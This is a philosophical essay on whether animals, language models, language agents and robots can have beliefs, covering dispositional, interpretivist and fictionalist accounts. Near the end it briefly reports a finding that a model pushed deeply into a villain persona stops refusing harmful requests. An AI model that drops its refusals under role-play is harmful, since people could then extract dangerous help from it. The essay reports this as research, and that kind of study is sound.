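
The more purposes an animal's state serves, the more it resembles a paradigmatic belief. If Malcolm's dog barks at the oak when it wants to chase the cat, we have some reason to say it believes the cat is there. We have much more reason if the dog also avoids the oak after being scratched by the cat and leads a second dog there, because a fixed response to cats wouldn't explain all three behaviors.

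Sensitivity to evidence also matters, and an animal can behave flexibly without it. Suppose the dog keeps barking at the tree after seeing the cat on the fence. It might enjoy barking at trees, or it might have a belief that it can't update. If it leaves the tree at once instead, it is treating the cat's position as something it can be wrong about.

Inference lets an animal act on more than what it has just seen or smelled. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus reportedly described a hunting dog that came to a three-way fork, sniffed at two of the paths, found no scent, and ran down the third without sniffing. If the story is true, the dog seems to have worked out by elimination which way its prey had gone, although it might have stopped sniffing just because it was in a hurry. Jones and Call tested a simpler version by giving chimpanzees information about the cup they hadn't chosen. The chimpanzees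 adjusted their choices accordingly, and Jones and Call conclude that reasoning by elimination doesn't depend on language.

Surprise is evidence that an animal expected something specific. In a 1928 study by Otto Tinklepaugh, a monkey watched him put a piece of banana under a cup, which he then secretly replaced with lettuce. The monkey picked up the cup, left the lettuce, searched for the banana and sometimes shrieked at him. Monkeys ordinarily eat lettuce, so it hadn't merely learned that the cup meant food. The experiment doesn't settle whether the monkey *felt* surprised, which matters to Schwitzgebel but not to a dispositionalist who cares only about behaviour.

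These features can occur separately, so they don't rank species in a single order. A rat may change what it does as soon as a food loses its appeal but be unable to weigh a rattle it hears against something it glimpses. A dog with all four features would lack very little by a model made for dogs, though it would still lack everything in the human stereotype that requires words, such as telling someone where the cat is or agreeing that it is there.

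## What dispositional accounts say about language models and robots

Unlike Malcolm's dog, a chatbot that only exchanges text can say that the cat is in the oak, agree with someone else who says so, and conclude that the cat is in a plant, but it can't run to the tree and look up. A robot with a built-in language model may be able to do all of these things. Whether either system feels anything is much more doubtful than whether a dog does. Dispositional accounts give different answers about such systems because they differ on which of these dispositions matter for belief.

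### Words without a body

Behaviourists hold that belief depends only on outward behaviour, not on what is inside the system. Schwitzgebel points out that, on this view, even a figure of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it somehow always acted as a believer would. Behaviourists can still disagree about which behaviour counts. If belief requires dispositions to move a body around the world people share, a robot might have beliefs but a text-only model could not. If dispositions to use language are enough, a text-only model might have beliefs too, perhaps if it could pass a rigorous Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

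A language model's lack of a body matters more for some beliefs than for others. People express the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena mostly in words, so a text-only model can match nearly all of the behaviour that goes with it. But someone who believes that the ice is thin also keeps off it, whereas the model can only write that it would. Unlike a paralysed person, the model has no disposition to move that something is blocking. In this respect it resembles Strawson's weather watchers, who could never act on their opinions about the weather, although the weather watchers have experiences.

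Many language models are now used for more than conversation. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss *language agents*, programs that give a language model a memory, a stream of observations and a way of making plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory, and the program records what the resident observes as sentences in a "memory stream". The language model rates these memories for importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One resident began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met everyone in town, invited them, asked what activities they would like and added their suggestions to the plan.

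Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a dispositional account *narrow* if it leaves out dispositions to have experiences and *wide* if it includes them. Robert Stalnaker's 1984 account is narrow and close to Marcus's. On his view, an agent believes something if it tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if that belief and its others were true. The party planner seems to have beliefs on this account. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for its believing something is its having a sentence with that content in its memory stream.

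That suggestion suits a dispositional account only if the program uses the sentence. Suppose the memory stream contains "the party starts at five", but the program never retrieves that memory and the agent plans to arrive at seven. The agent then stores the sentence but lacks the dispositions that go with believing it. A behaviourist who requires bodily action may also deny that the party planner has beliefs, since it walks about only in a simulated town. Plain chatbots are harder to classify than language agents, even on narrow accounts. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* leaves open whether chatbots have robust dispositions to act.

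Interpretivists ask whether attributing beliefs and desires to the agent makes good sense of what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that unless we attribute to the agent the goal of holding a party, little connects the conversations it had that day. On Curry's version of interpretivism, the agent could have beliefs by fitting a model that people had developed for software, even if it only partly fitted their model of human believers.

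### Whether a believer has to feel anything

On Schwitzgebel's account, if the party planner has no experiences, it is at best an in-between believer, however well it plans. The same is true of any chatbot. To say whether either fully believes anything, we would have to know whether it is conscious. When he wrote, most scientists and most of the public thought no AI system was yet meaningfully conscious. He expected that agreement to break down soon and not to return for a long time, because every test of consciousness depends on assumptions that some experts reject. Some experts hold, for example, that only living things can be conscious. The public may already be divided. Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious.

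Schwitzgebel includes experience in his account of belief because people want to know not only what others will do but also what they silently doubt, what makes them nervous and what they are paying attention to. He thinks this interest is most vivid when someone says one thing while inwardly thinking the opposite. But that example shows only that experience matters when it conflicts with behaviour, which cannot happen in a being with no experience.

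Philosophers call a being that behaves exactly as we do but feels nothing a *zombie*. Schwitzgebel accepts that people probably disagree about whether a zombie would have beliefs, and cites a 2021 study of such intuitions by Fischer and Sytsma. He can say that we should expect disagreement about an in-between case. The disagreement could also mean that some people's concept of belief requires experience and other people's doesn't.

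Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think belief doesn't require consciousness. In their example, an advanced species of aliens makes contact with us. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether their minds were built in a way that produces consciousness. If we knew that belief required consciousness, we could conclude from their beliefs that they were conscious. Since we would still be unsure, it seems that belief doesn't require consciousness.

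Schwitzgebel can question whether we would know that the aliens had beliefs in the full sense. We might know only that they had most of the pattern, and that might be enough for us to negotiate with them. It is also hard to keep in mind that the aliens might not be conscious. People who picture them stepping out of a spaceship probably picture them as feeling something, which may be why it seems so natural to say that they believe things. Shevlin describes aliens with industry and art but perhaps nothing like our emotions, moods or pain, and argues that we could hardly interpret their behaviour without attributing beliefs to them. His example is good evidence that belief doesn't require feelings like ours, but his aliens might have experiences of other kinds.

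Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that few theories of belief say an experience must accompany it. Schwitzgebel requires only a disposition to have certain experiences. Harry believes plaid ties are hideous even while asleep, because he would still wince if he woke up and saw one. But a system that can't feel anything has no dispositions of that kind.

They also object that Schwitzgebel offers no argument for preferring his account to a narrow one that includes cognitive dispositions. His later work does offer one, which appeals to what people care about. But another of his practical arguments supports the narrow account. He argued that we would mostly need a word for what Trina and Jordan share, despite their different inner architectures. If Trina were conscious and nobody could tell whether Jordan was, we would want a word for what they share for much the same reason. Schwitzgebel seems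 to recognise this, because he ends his paper by saying that insisting on consciousness may soon look old-fashioned and "not superficial enough".

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel supplies such a word himself. A system has belief* if it has the right behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that one can spell out in terms of behavioural ones. The term is neutral about whether the system feels anything. For language models he gives five conditions. A model believes* that P if:

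- it consistently says that P, or something with similar content, when someone asks about P directly;
- it often says so when P is relevant to something else it is writing, for example when P supports Q and someone has asked about Q;
- it rarely denies P, or writes what would be a claim of ignorance if a person wrote it, and it rarely denies what plainly follows from P given its other beliefs*;
- when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to the truth of what it is about to write, it commonly says that Q or enters a state that makes it easier to say so later;
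- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

One of his examples is the belief* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. A model that believes* this will answer "cobalt", not "iron", when a student asks which element is two places to the right of manganese. It will use the same fact when helping her with a chart of the metals. If it also believes* that the symbol for cobalt is Co, it will write Co in the correct square. It will keep its answer if she only asks "Are you sure?", because her question isn't evidence that the answer is wrong.

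In March 2025, Schwitzgebel put this question to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It first answered iron, then worked out that the atomic number must be 27 and again said iron. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and ended by answering cobalt. Schwitzgebel also asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs. It sometimes preferred waffles, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes declined to choose. He concluded that the models of that time did not generally meet his conditions, although they did very well on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

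The model's failures on cobalt and waffles are different in kind. It got a fact about cobalt wrong and contradicted itself in a single reply, but there is no fact about waffles for it to get wrong. A person who had never thought about the matter might also give different answers on different days, and we would say only that she had no settled opinion.

Both models are now well out of date, and a leading model today would be very unlikely to make mistakes about cobalt. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models, ranging from small ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For each case, they inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the model's other answers and decisions. The predictions were good for the most capable models and poor for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether this is real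 belief, but their result suggests that the most capable models now have much of the consistency that Schwitzgebel found lacking, at least on the kinds of problem in the study.

His conditions use deliberately vague words such as "consistently" and "rarely". He thinks we should attribute belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. The third condition also needs something like the excuses that apply to Joe and his beer. For example, a model may deny that cobalt comes after iron only because a user asked it for a story about a world without cobalt.

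### The robot and the missing pills

Schwitzgebel's example is a robot that assists nurses. At pill time it rolls into a patient's room. People will naturally say that it knows where the pills are if it goes straight to the second drawer on the left, and that it doesn't if it has to search the room. If someone moves the pills while the robot is away, as Anne moved Sally's marble, and the robot goes to the old drawer, the natural explanation is that it thinks the pills are still there.

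Going to the old drawer isn't enough by itself, because a machine with a fixed route would go there too. Schwitzgebel's robot also tells people that the pills are in the drawer. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether somebody has moved the pills, and it starts a search or calls for help. At the very least, it doesn't hold out an empty hand to the patient, as the fixed-route machine might. The robot uses the same information for several purposes, which is what Starzak and Newen look for in animals.

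The robot can match more of the human pattern than a text-only model, because people can compare what it says with what it does. If it said that the pills were in the cupboard but kept rolling to the drawer, it would be an in-between case even of belief*. If its words and movements agreed but it felt nothing, Schwitzgebel would call it a paradigm case of belief* and at best an in-between case of belief.

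He expects people who work with such machines to find this way of talking practically unavoidable. A nurse who hears that the robot thinks the pills are in the drawer knows at once why it went there and what she needs to tell it. People will want to say similar things about a delivery robot that takes a detour because a pavement is closed, or a companion robot that remembers a friend's birthday.

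### Four ways of talking

Suppose a student says that her chatbot thinks the library closes at six. She could mean this in several ways.

| Way of talking | What it commits her to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Literal attribution | The chatbot is in the same general kind of state as a person who believes this | Whether it is conscious, unless belief requires that |
| Belief* | It tends to answer, infer and act in the right ways | Whether it feels anything, and so whether this is full belief |
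| Quasi-belief | One can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing this | Whether this is belief at all |
| Fiction | The remark belongs to a useful pretence | Whether the library really closes at six |

If a student says that a language model believes something and means it literally, whether she is right depends on what belief is, even if she has no theory of it. Shevlin thinks that language models would probably fail the tests of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who require believers to have human quirks such as discomfort at contrary evidence. He prefers to treat belief as a "shallow" concept, which applies whatever the underlying mechanism. Mental imagery is a "deeper" concept. Some people who report no mental images can still tell whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, and we say that they do this *without* imagery rather than with another kind of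 imagery. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It argues that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute undemanding states such as belief and knowledge to language models, though further evidence could defeat that reason, and that we should be more careful about attributing consciousness.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers avoids the question of what belief is. He says that a system *quasi-believes* something if its behaviour is interpretable, in an appropriate way, as believing it. This is how interpretivists define belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as saying that most philosophers think being interpretable in this way isn't enough for belief. A programmer can still say that a model quasi-believes it is writing code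 for Linux, and predict which commands it will use, without arguing about whether it has a mind.

Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap". Even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them if it keeps a map of the apartment. Congdon objects that we therefore learn little from the term about what is special about language models, since even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, might quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* are a little more demanding, because a model must use each proposition in several ways and keep to it. Neither term implies that a system *lacks* real beliefs. Joe, who really believes that there is beer in his fridge, also believes* and quasi-believes it. So someone who says that a chatbot "only" quasi-believes something is adding the claim that it doesn't really believe it, which isn't part of the definition.

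In *What we talk about when we talk about mental states*, Drayson (2021) explains that a *fictionalist* about a subject thinks people who seem to be stating facts about it are really taking part in a pretence. The fictionalist therefore needn't accept that the things these people mention exist. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) applies this to what chatbots "say". He argues that on most theories of meaning their output is literally meaningless, because they have no intention to communicate, follow no linguistic conventions and lack the right connections to things in the world. Yet someone who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory explains this by proposing that she is playing a game of make-believe in which the sounds are an answer. Objects can serve as props in such games whatever their makers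 intended. An actor playing one of Caesar's assassins can use a banana as a dagger, and a story would still be readable if cracks in a rock happened to spell it out.

People can also use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot and learns where the town is. On Mallory's view, "Siri says that the film is on at eight" is literally false, but the listener can still learn from it when to arrive. Siri is a better guide than a Ouija board because its output depends reliably on the facts.

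Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He worried about "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had really believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

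This account is plausible for the secretary, and perhaps for people who chat to a fictional companion for fun, but less so for the third of survey participants who said they had believed their chatbot was conscious. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded, and he limits his theory to the chatbots of his time. Shevlin adds that companies design many companion apps to make pretence hard to sustain. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that worries about emotional dependence and exploitation remain even if users are engaging with a fiction.

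Shevlin raises another problem for fictionalists, who must explain why treating a chatbot as a believer works so well if nothing in it has beliefs. We can often predict what a fictional character will do because an author or actor with real beliefs has worked it out. One answer is that the chatbot's training text came from people who did have beliefs. Shevlin thinks this answer suits early models, which wandered from one voice to another, better than current ones, which keep a steady character while taking in new information and cooperating with other agents. *Fictionalism about Personas* replies that realists have a harder task, because they must explain how training could produce the character's mental states in the model.

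*Defending mental fictionalism* (Toon, 2025) extends fictionalism to human minds as well. Toon thinks people describe the mind as an inner world modelled on the outer world of speech and writing. He holds that this inner world doesn't exist, but that talking as if it did helps us make sense of what people do. An earlier chapter, *Fictionalism and intentionality*, defends the view against the objection that pretending is itself a mental state. Mallory thinks that if a friend and a chatbot both produce the words "the library closes at six", only the friend literally says anything. On Toon's view, talk of the friend's inner beliefs is also a fiction, so the fact that such talk is fictional wouldn't distinguish her from the chatbot.

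### The case for caution

Critics say that describing machines as having beliefs can mislead people even when it is useful. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretivists attribute too many mental states. We can predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue by supposing that it knows how to play, but it may only be processing data about positions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on narrow and interpretivist accounts, quite simple systems can have beliefs, including programs that just learn by trial and error to reach a goal. DeVita adds that words such as "believe" and "know" normally refer to states of living minds and brains, so using them may lead people to assume that a machine has similar states. He thinks the concept of quasi-belief avoids this problem but is hollow.

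He proposes describing models with neutral diagrams called *cognitive graphs*. In a "K-state", which stands in for knowledge, a query leads to an information base and then to a definite output. A "B-state", which stands in for belief, also has a certainty between 0 and 1. When asked what colour the sky is, a model in a B-state might give several shades of blue, each with a probability.

DeVita's claim that interpretivists attribute too much depends partly on assuming that belief is a brain state, which both interpretivists and dispositionalists deny. His claim that the words mislead is stronger, because it depends on what listeners will assume, whatever belief turns out to be. But his replacement, the B-state, is closer to a credence than to a belief. It describes how a system answers questions and, unlike a belief, doesn't explain why the nursing robot goes to one drawer and then calls for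 help.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan gave the best-known warning of this kind in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He considered a simple question-answering system that correctly says Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. The language model inside it calculates which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowing any fact about stars. Shanahan allowed that the model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but he held that nothing can have beliefs about the world unless it can update them appropriately on evidence from the world. The simple system can't do this, whereas a person whose answer about Burundi is doubted can look at a map or ask a friend.

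Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that he was concerned with when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and did not mean that no machine could ever have beliefs. He sees a series of systems to which the word applies better and better. A bare language model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger program. A chatbot at least behaves, but it can't go over to a pot, look inside and report whether it is full of water. For Shanahan, the word's original use is in situations like this, where someone finds something out and changes what she does and says. Less caution is needed as developers add vision, then tools such as web search, and then a body. He likewise holds in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) that literal talk of belief becomes increasingly legitimate as systems gain ways of consulting the outside world.

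Many current systems therefore meet much of Shanahan's original objection. Chatbots can search the web, run programs and examine photographs, and the nursing robot can look in the drawer. But in 2022 he also warned that a system with these abilities may still respond to the wrong thing. A model that says there is a dog in a picture may be reacting to a kennel. Researchers can test for this by showing it a picture of a kennel without a dog, or by leaving the nursing robot's pill bottle in place but empty.

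Such systems may also not retain what they learn. Because their weights ordinarily stay fixed, new information remains only in the context or in a separate memory. A chatbot might look up the library's new closing time, use it correctly for an hour, and give another student the old time the next morning. It would then resemble Ben, who reads that the bridge is closed and drives to it anyway. It is debatable, though, whether both students were talking to the same believer. A system with a reliable memory would do better. Shanahan's remaining point in 2022 was that people learn language by living and acting together, and neither web search nor a camera gives a machine that history. On a dispositional account, this history matters only if it affects the machine's dispositions.

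### Whether the asterisk will disappear

Schwitzgebel predicts that people will stop pronouncing the asterisk because the familiar words are easier to say. He expects that saying a robot "believes" something will stretch the word at first. In time, he thinks, this use will seem literal, and asking whether the robot *really* believes it will sound like a philosopher's quibble. Shanahan also suggested in 2022 that living with such systems might change how people use "believes" and "thinks", or lead them to introduce new words instead.

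People already use "thinks" for devices much simpler than chatbots, as in Shanahan's example "My phone thinks we're in the car park." He considered such remarks harmless because nobody takes them seriously enough to ask a watch to get it right next time. But people do ask this of chatbots, and it often works, at least for the rest of the conversation. This is some evidence that people mean more by "thinks" when they talk about a chatbot.

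Even so, a useful figure of speech doesn't always become literal. Shevlin discusses the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether computers can think is like asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, although the machines do roughly what birds and fish do. Someone who knew only how the machines worked couldn't have predicted this difference. It would be a better sign that the meaning had shifted if speakers stood by the word when challenged, but most people would take it back if they had used it about a phone.

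Some people would still object to applying the word "belief" to a language model. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), an imaginary speaker tries to describe a model's "beliefs". When the audience objects, the speaker offers "belief-like representation" and then "risk representations", but someone still protests that models don't feel things. One satirical sketch is weak evidence about usage, but it suggests that people may find it hard to separate such terms from feeling. Some words may also come to sound literal sooner than others. If Westra is right that English speakers tend to use "think" to track what others take to be true and "believe" for commitments that express who they are, then "the robot thinks the pills are in the drawer" should sound literal well before "the robot believes" does.

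Schwitzgebel's prediction is about language, and it seems likely to come true for "thinks" and "knows" but less certain for "believes". If the meaning of "believes" changes, people will be correct to say that the nursing robot believes the pills are in the drawer, even if the robot hasn't changed. A patient who wants to know whether her companion robot feels anything when it remembers her birthday will then have to ask using different words.

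## Whether the account finds belief in too many things

Critics suspect that an account based on surface patterns will count almost anything as a believer. If a nursing robot can believe that the pills are in a drawer because of how it moves and talks, then a thermostat, which also responds sensibly to its surroundings, might believe that the room is cold.

### Thermostats and chess computers

A thermostat set to 19 degrees turns the heating on when its sensor reads less than 19. A person who believed the room was cold might do the same, but she would also put on a jumper, shut the window and suspect the boiler if the radiator stayed cool. The thermostat has only the first of these dispositions, and even that one fails easily. If someone holds a match under the sensor, the heating stays off in a freezing room. A dispositionalist doesn't need to examine the thermostat's mechanism to deny that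 it believes anything, because it has so little of the relevant pattern of dispositions.

A chess computer has more of the pattern, since it defends its pieces and exploits its opponent's mistakes, and Dennett was willing to call it a believer. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin replies that its "beliefs", and the conclusions it draws from them, all concern one game. A language model's belief-like states cover almost everything people can put into words, and it can combine them to reach new conclusions. Shevlin conjectures that people and language models share something worth a scientific name, whereas anything they both share with chess computers would be too general to explain much. He compares this with vision, which a biologist interested in animals generally can study in both insects and vertebrates, even though they detect light with different kinds of cell. Nobody has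 yet identified what people and language models would share in the case of belief.

Engineers could also improve the thermostat step by step. It might check a second sensor when a reading looked odd, prompt someone to shut the window, and order fuel before a cold week. No single addition would make it a believer, but the final version would resemble the nursing robot, and attributing beliefs to it would no longer seem absurd.

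### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block described a harder case in 1981, as a counterexample to the Turing test. In Millière and Buckner's summary (*The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026), a machine converses intelligently by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges for what the user has typed and giving the matching reply.

Such a table would be enormous. Suppose users have only 1,000 words and every remark is ten words long. Then there are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible remarks. To cover five remarks by the user, the table needs about (10³⁰)⁵ = 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

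Up to its limit of five remarks, the machine has all the verbal dispositions of a believer. It gives the right answer about cobalt however the user words the question, and draws the obvious conclusions. It even seems to learn, because its table has separate entries for conversations in which the user has mentioned a new fact. It can't act on what it says, but neither can a text-only chatbot. If verbal dispositions are enough for belief, the only behavioural reason to exclude the machine is that it stops replying after the fifth remark, and a bigger table would delay that for as long as one likes.

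Schwitzgebel can say that the machine is at best an in-between believer because it feels nothing. The main reason for thinking that it feels nothing is how it works inside, but he can consistently treat inner structure as *evidence* about experience while denying that belief consists in having that structure. A dispositionalist who leaves experience out can't reply this way, and must either accept the machine as a believer or add a condition about what produces the answers, for example that the same stored information must contribute to many of them. Block's machine would fail that condition, because erasing one entry would spoil only one reply about cobalt, in one conversation.

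Language models are not machines of this kind. Millière and Buckner point out that they memorise some of their training text word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in it, and that they can memorise only so much. Any machine of realistic size that can talk sensibly about any topic must do something other than look up whole conversations. So the right behaviour is good evidence of a richer inner structure in any machine that people will actually meet.

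### Actors and the parts they play

An actor in a murder play says that the wine is poisoned, refuses to drink it and turns pale when another character lifts the glass. During the performance, she behaves much like someone who believes the wine is poisoned. But she finishes the bottle after the show, and if a colleague really collapsed on stage, she would call for a doctor without mentioning the wine. She also feels no alarm about the wine beyond what she has worked up for the part. Her dispositions fit the belief only within the performance, so we can tell that she lacks it without looking inside her head.

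An actor who never dropped the part would be harder to exclude from the believers. If she kept it up when alone but silently thought that the wine was harmless, Schwitzgebel could appeal to that thought. A behaviourist would have to find some circumstance, perhaps a large enough bribe, that would make her drink the wine. If she had no such thought and no circumstance would make her drink, it would be unclear why her behaviour should still be called acting.

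Even a fictional character can seem to have beliefs of its own. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons and Dragons, with Roberta speaking for a Ruthless Queen and Callum for a bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next outburst from her desire for order at court. But Keeling and Street deny that the Queen has a mind, because one can predict the game just as well by supposing that Roberta wants to keep the pretence going and has certain ideas about the Queen. This explanation requires two minds rather than four, and it also covers the moments when someone breaks character to argue about the rules.

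### Role-play without a player

In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues suggested thinking of a chatbot's conversation as role-play. Shevlin calls the stronger view, that chatbots have no mental states behind the role they play, "mere roleplay". That view fits some of what chatbots say. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office, Claude said it would deliver goods to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Hardly anything else Claude could do fitted that statement, so a dispositionalist wouldn't count it as a belief either.

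As a general theory, the view doesn't explain what takes Roberta's place when nobody is playing the character. Shevlin raised this problem for fictionalists, who then need another explanation for why treating the character as a believer works so well. One answer is that its training text is enough. Shevlin compares this answer to "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. The resulting story can be readable even though nobody planned it, but current assistants are more consistent than that.

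Keeling and Street find no one who is playing the chatbot's character. They argue that the language model itself is a poor candidate, because several models may contribute to one conversation, and because a finetuned model that is not writing a dialogue behaves much as it did before finetuning, with no recognisable psychology. They also deny that the user is playing both parts, like Chuck in the film *Cast Away*, who befriends a volleyball called Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson would "do" next, since Wilson does nothing. By contrast, two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and find out. Keeling and Street conclude that the character itself plausibly has beliefs.

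They accept that a model told only "You are a pirate" may produce a string of clichés that people can explain without mentioning a mind. They also argue as interpretivists and don't try to show that interpretivism is true, so someone who thinks belief requires more than predictability can accept that there is no player and conclude that nobody believes anything.

The test for the actor also applies to a chatbot's roles. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish shallow roles from *personas*, which are stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They cite a finding that a helpful assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character does not. The assistant's villainy, like the actor's fear of the wine, shows only in how it speaks, but the other model's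 villainy also affects what it will do.

### Words learned from believers

Developers train language models on text by people who mostly believed what they wrote. A model could therefore produce a believer's sentences whether or not it believed anything, which makes those sentences weak evidence. Probability theory makes the point precisely:

*odds after hearing the words = odds before × (chance of the words if the state is present ÷ chance of the words if it is absent)*

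Suppose a friend says "I'm hungry" on 60 per cent of the occasions when she is hungry and on 3 per cent of the occasions when she isn't. Hearing her say it multiplies the odds that she is hungry by 20. A companion chatbot that has learned to chat about dinner might say it equally often whether or not it was hungry. In that case, hearing the chatbot say it would not change the odds that it was hungry.

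Shevlin accepts this reasoning for what chatbots say about their own feelings. He distinguishes it from the "mindless machines" view, which often rests on the claim that a model is *just* multiplying matrices or predicting the next word. Against that claim, he cites the neuroscientist David Marr's point that one system can have several correct descriptions. For example, a person can be described as detecting whether a room is too hot, as comparing signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive nerve cells, or as sending those signals up the spinal cord to the brain, and all three descriptions are true. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's training to predict words that it can do nothing else.

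Shevlin, Keeling and Street develop this reply with Alex Grzankowski in *Deflating Deflationism*. Some critics say we don't need beliefs to explain a model's output because its training already explains it. This objection works only if the two explanations compete and the one from training is better. Often they don't compete. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a reasoning task, so training on prediction might teach a model to reason. The explanation from training also fits any output, so we can't use it to predict whether a model will pass a new test, as we can with the claim that the model understands something.

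Other critics say that training rules out the mental state. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that models can't understand language because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The four philosophers answer that a model may learn to represent what people mean, especially when developers finetune it on human preferences, and that nobody has established what kind of history a system needs to understand language. But they agree that training plausibly competes with consciousness as an explanation of why a model *reports* experiences.

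On a dispositional account, the origin of a belief usually doesn't matter. A pupil who learned by rote where cobalt is in the periodic table and a chemist who worked it out can believe the same thing if they now have the right dispositions. Training matters because it affects how much we can infer from a single answer. A model may have memorised the sentence about cobalt without being able to use it. Suppose an examiner asks it to correct a faulty chart, solve a puzzle that depends on cobalt's position, and do two more unfamiliar tasks. If a model with the wide disposition would pass each task 90 per cent of the time, and one with only a memorised sentence 30 per cent, each pass multiplies the odds that the model has the wide disposition by 3, and four independent passes multiply them by 81.

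This reply is strong for behavioural and cognitive dispositions but much weaker for phenomenal ones, because further tests of the same kind only yield more words and actions, which a model might produce without feeling anything. Anyone who thinks belief requires experience still has reason to discount a model's words as evidence of belief.

Failures need careful interpretation too. *Deflating Deflationism* compares a model that fails on small variations of a task to a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon says "that boy is my son" after the boy's father dies, and the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some older models gave that answer even when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died. But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the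 Ark, many say two, although they know that it was Noah. The mistake shows that people sometimes answer before using everything they know, and we don't conclude from it that they have no beliefs about the story.

### Which thing would be the believer

Suppose Priya and Tom share a house and use the same chatbot in separate conversations, with no shared memory. Priya tells it that the spare key is under the flowerpot. Tom has since moved the key, and tells it the key is in the desk drawer. Each then asks for a note to the plumber. Priya's note directs the plumber to the flowerpot, and Tom's directs him to the desk. When they ask about burglars, the chatbot warns only Priya about the flowerpot.

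| Candidate | What it believes about the key | How stable its profile is |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing definite, since the answer depends on the text they process | Very stable on general facts, but with no settled answer about the key |
| The assistant character across all conversations | That it is in both places, or neither | Steady in manner and values, but divided about the key |
| Each single conversation | That it is under the flowerpot (Priya's) or in the drawer (Tom's) | Steady until the conversation ends or someone corrects it |

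Priya's and Tom's conversations use the same weights and don't change them. The weights support a disposition to say "flowerpot" after one text and "drawer" after another, which is not what we expect of someone who believes either. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the model as the thing people talk to, partly because it doesn't change during a conversation and partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts. The hardware is no better a candidate for the believer, because successive steps of Priya's conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, on machines that are serving many other people at the same time.

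Chalmers wants a candidate that really handles the inputs and outputs, lasts through the conversation, has coherent beliefs and desires, has the ones it seems to have, and forms a single system. He settles on the *thread*, a series of processing steps, each of which takes over the record of the conversation from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* gives his comparison of the thread to an Amazon shopping cart. Many computers around the world maintain the cart, but it is still a real virtual object that keeps its contents while the customer shops.

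Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use interpretivism to reach a similar answer. They look for the thing whose behavior people can best predict by attributing a fairly simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires to it, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. Attributing one set of beliefs to the whole model leads to poor predictions, because that set would have to include both locations of the key, but attributing a separate set to each conversation lets people predict both notes to the plumber. Goldstein suspects that much talk of role-play comes from looking for the beliefs of the model as a whole, when each conversation is roughly its own agent.

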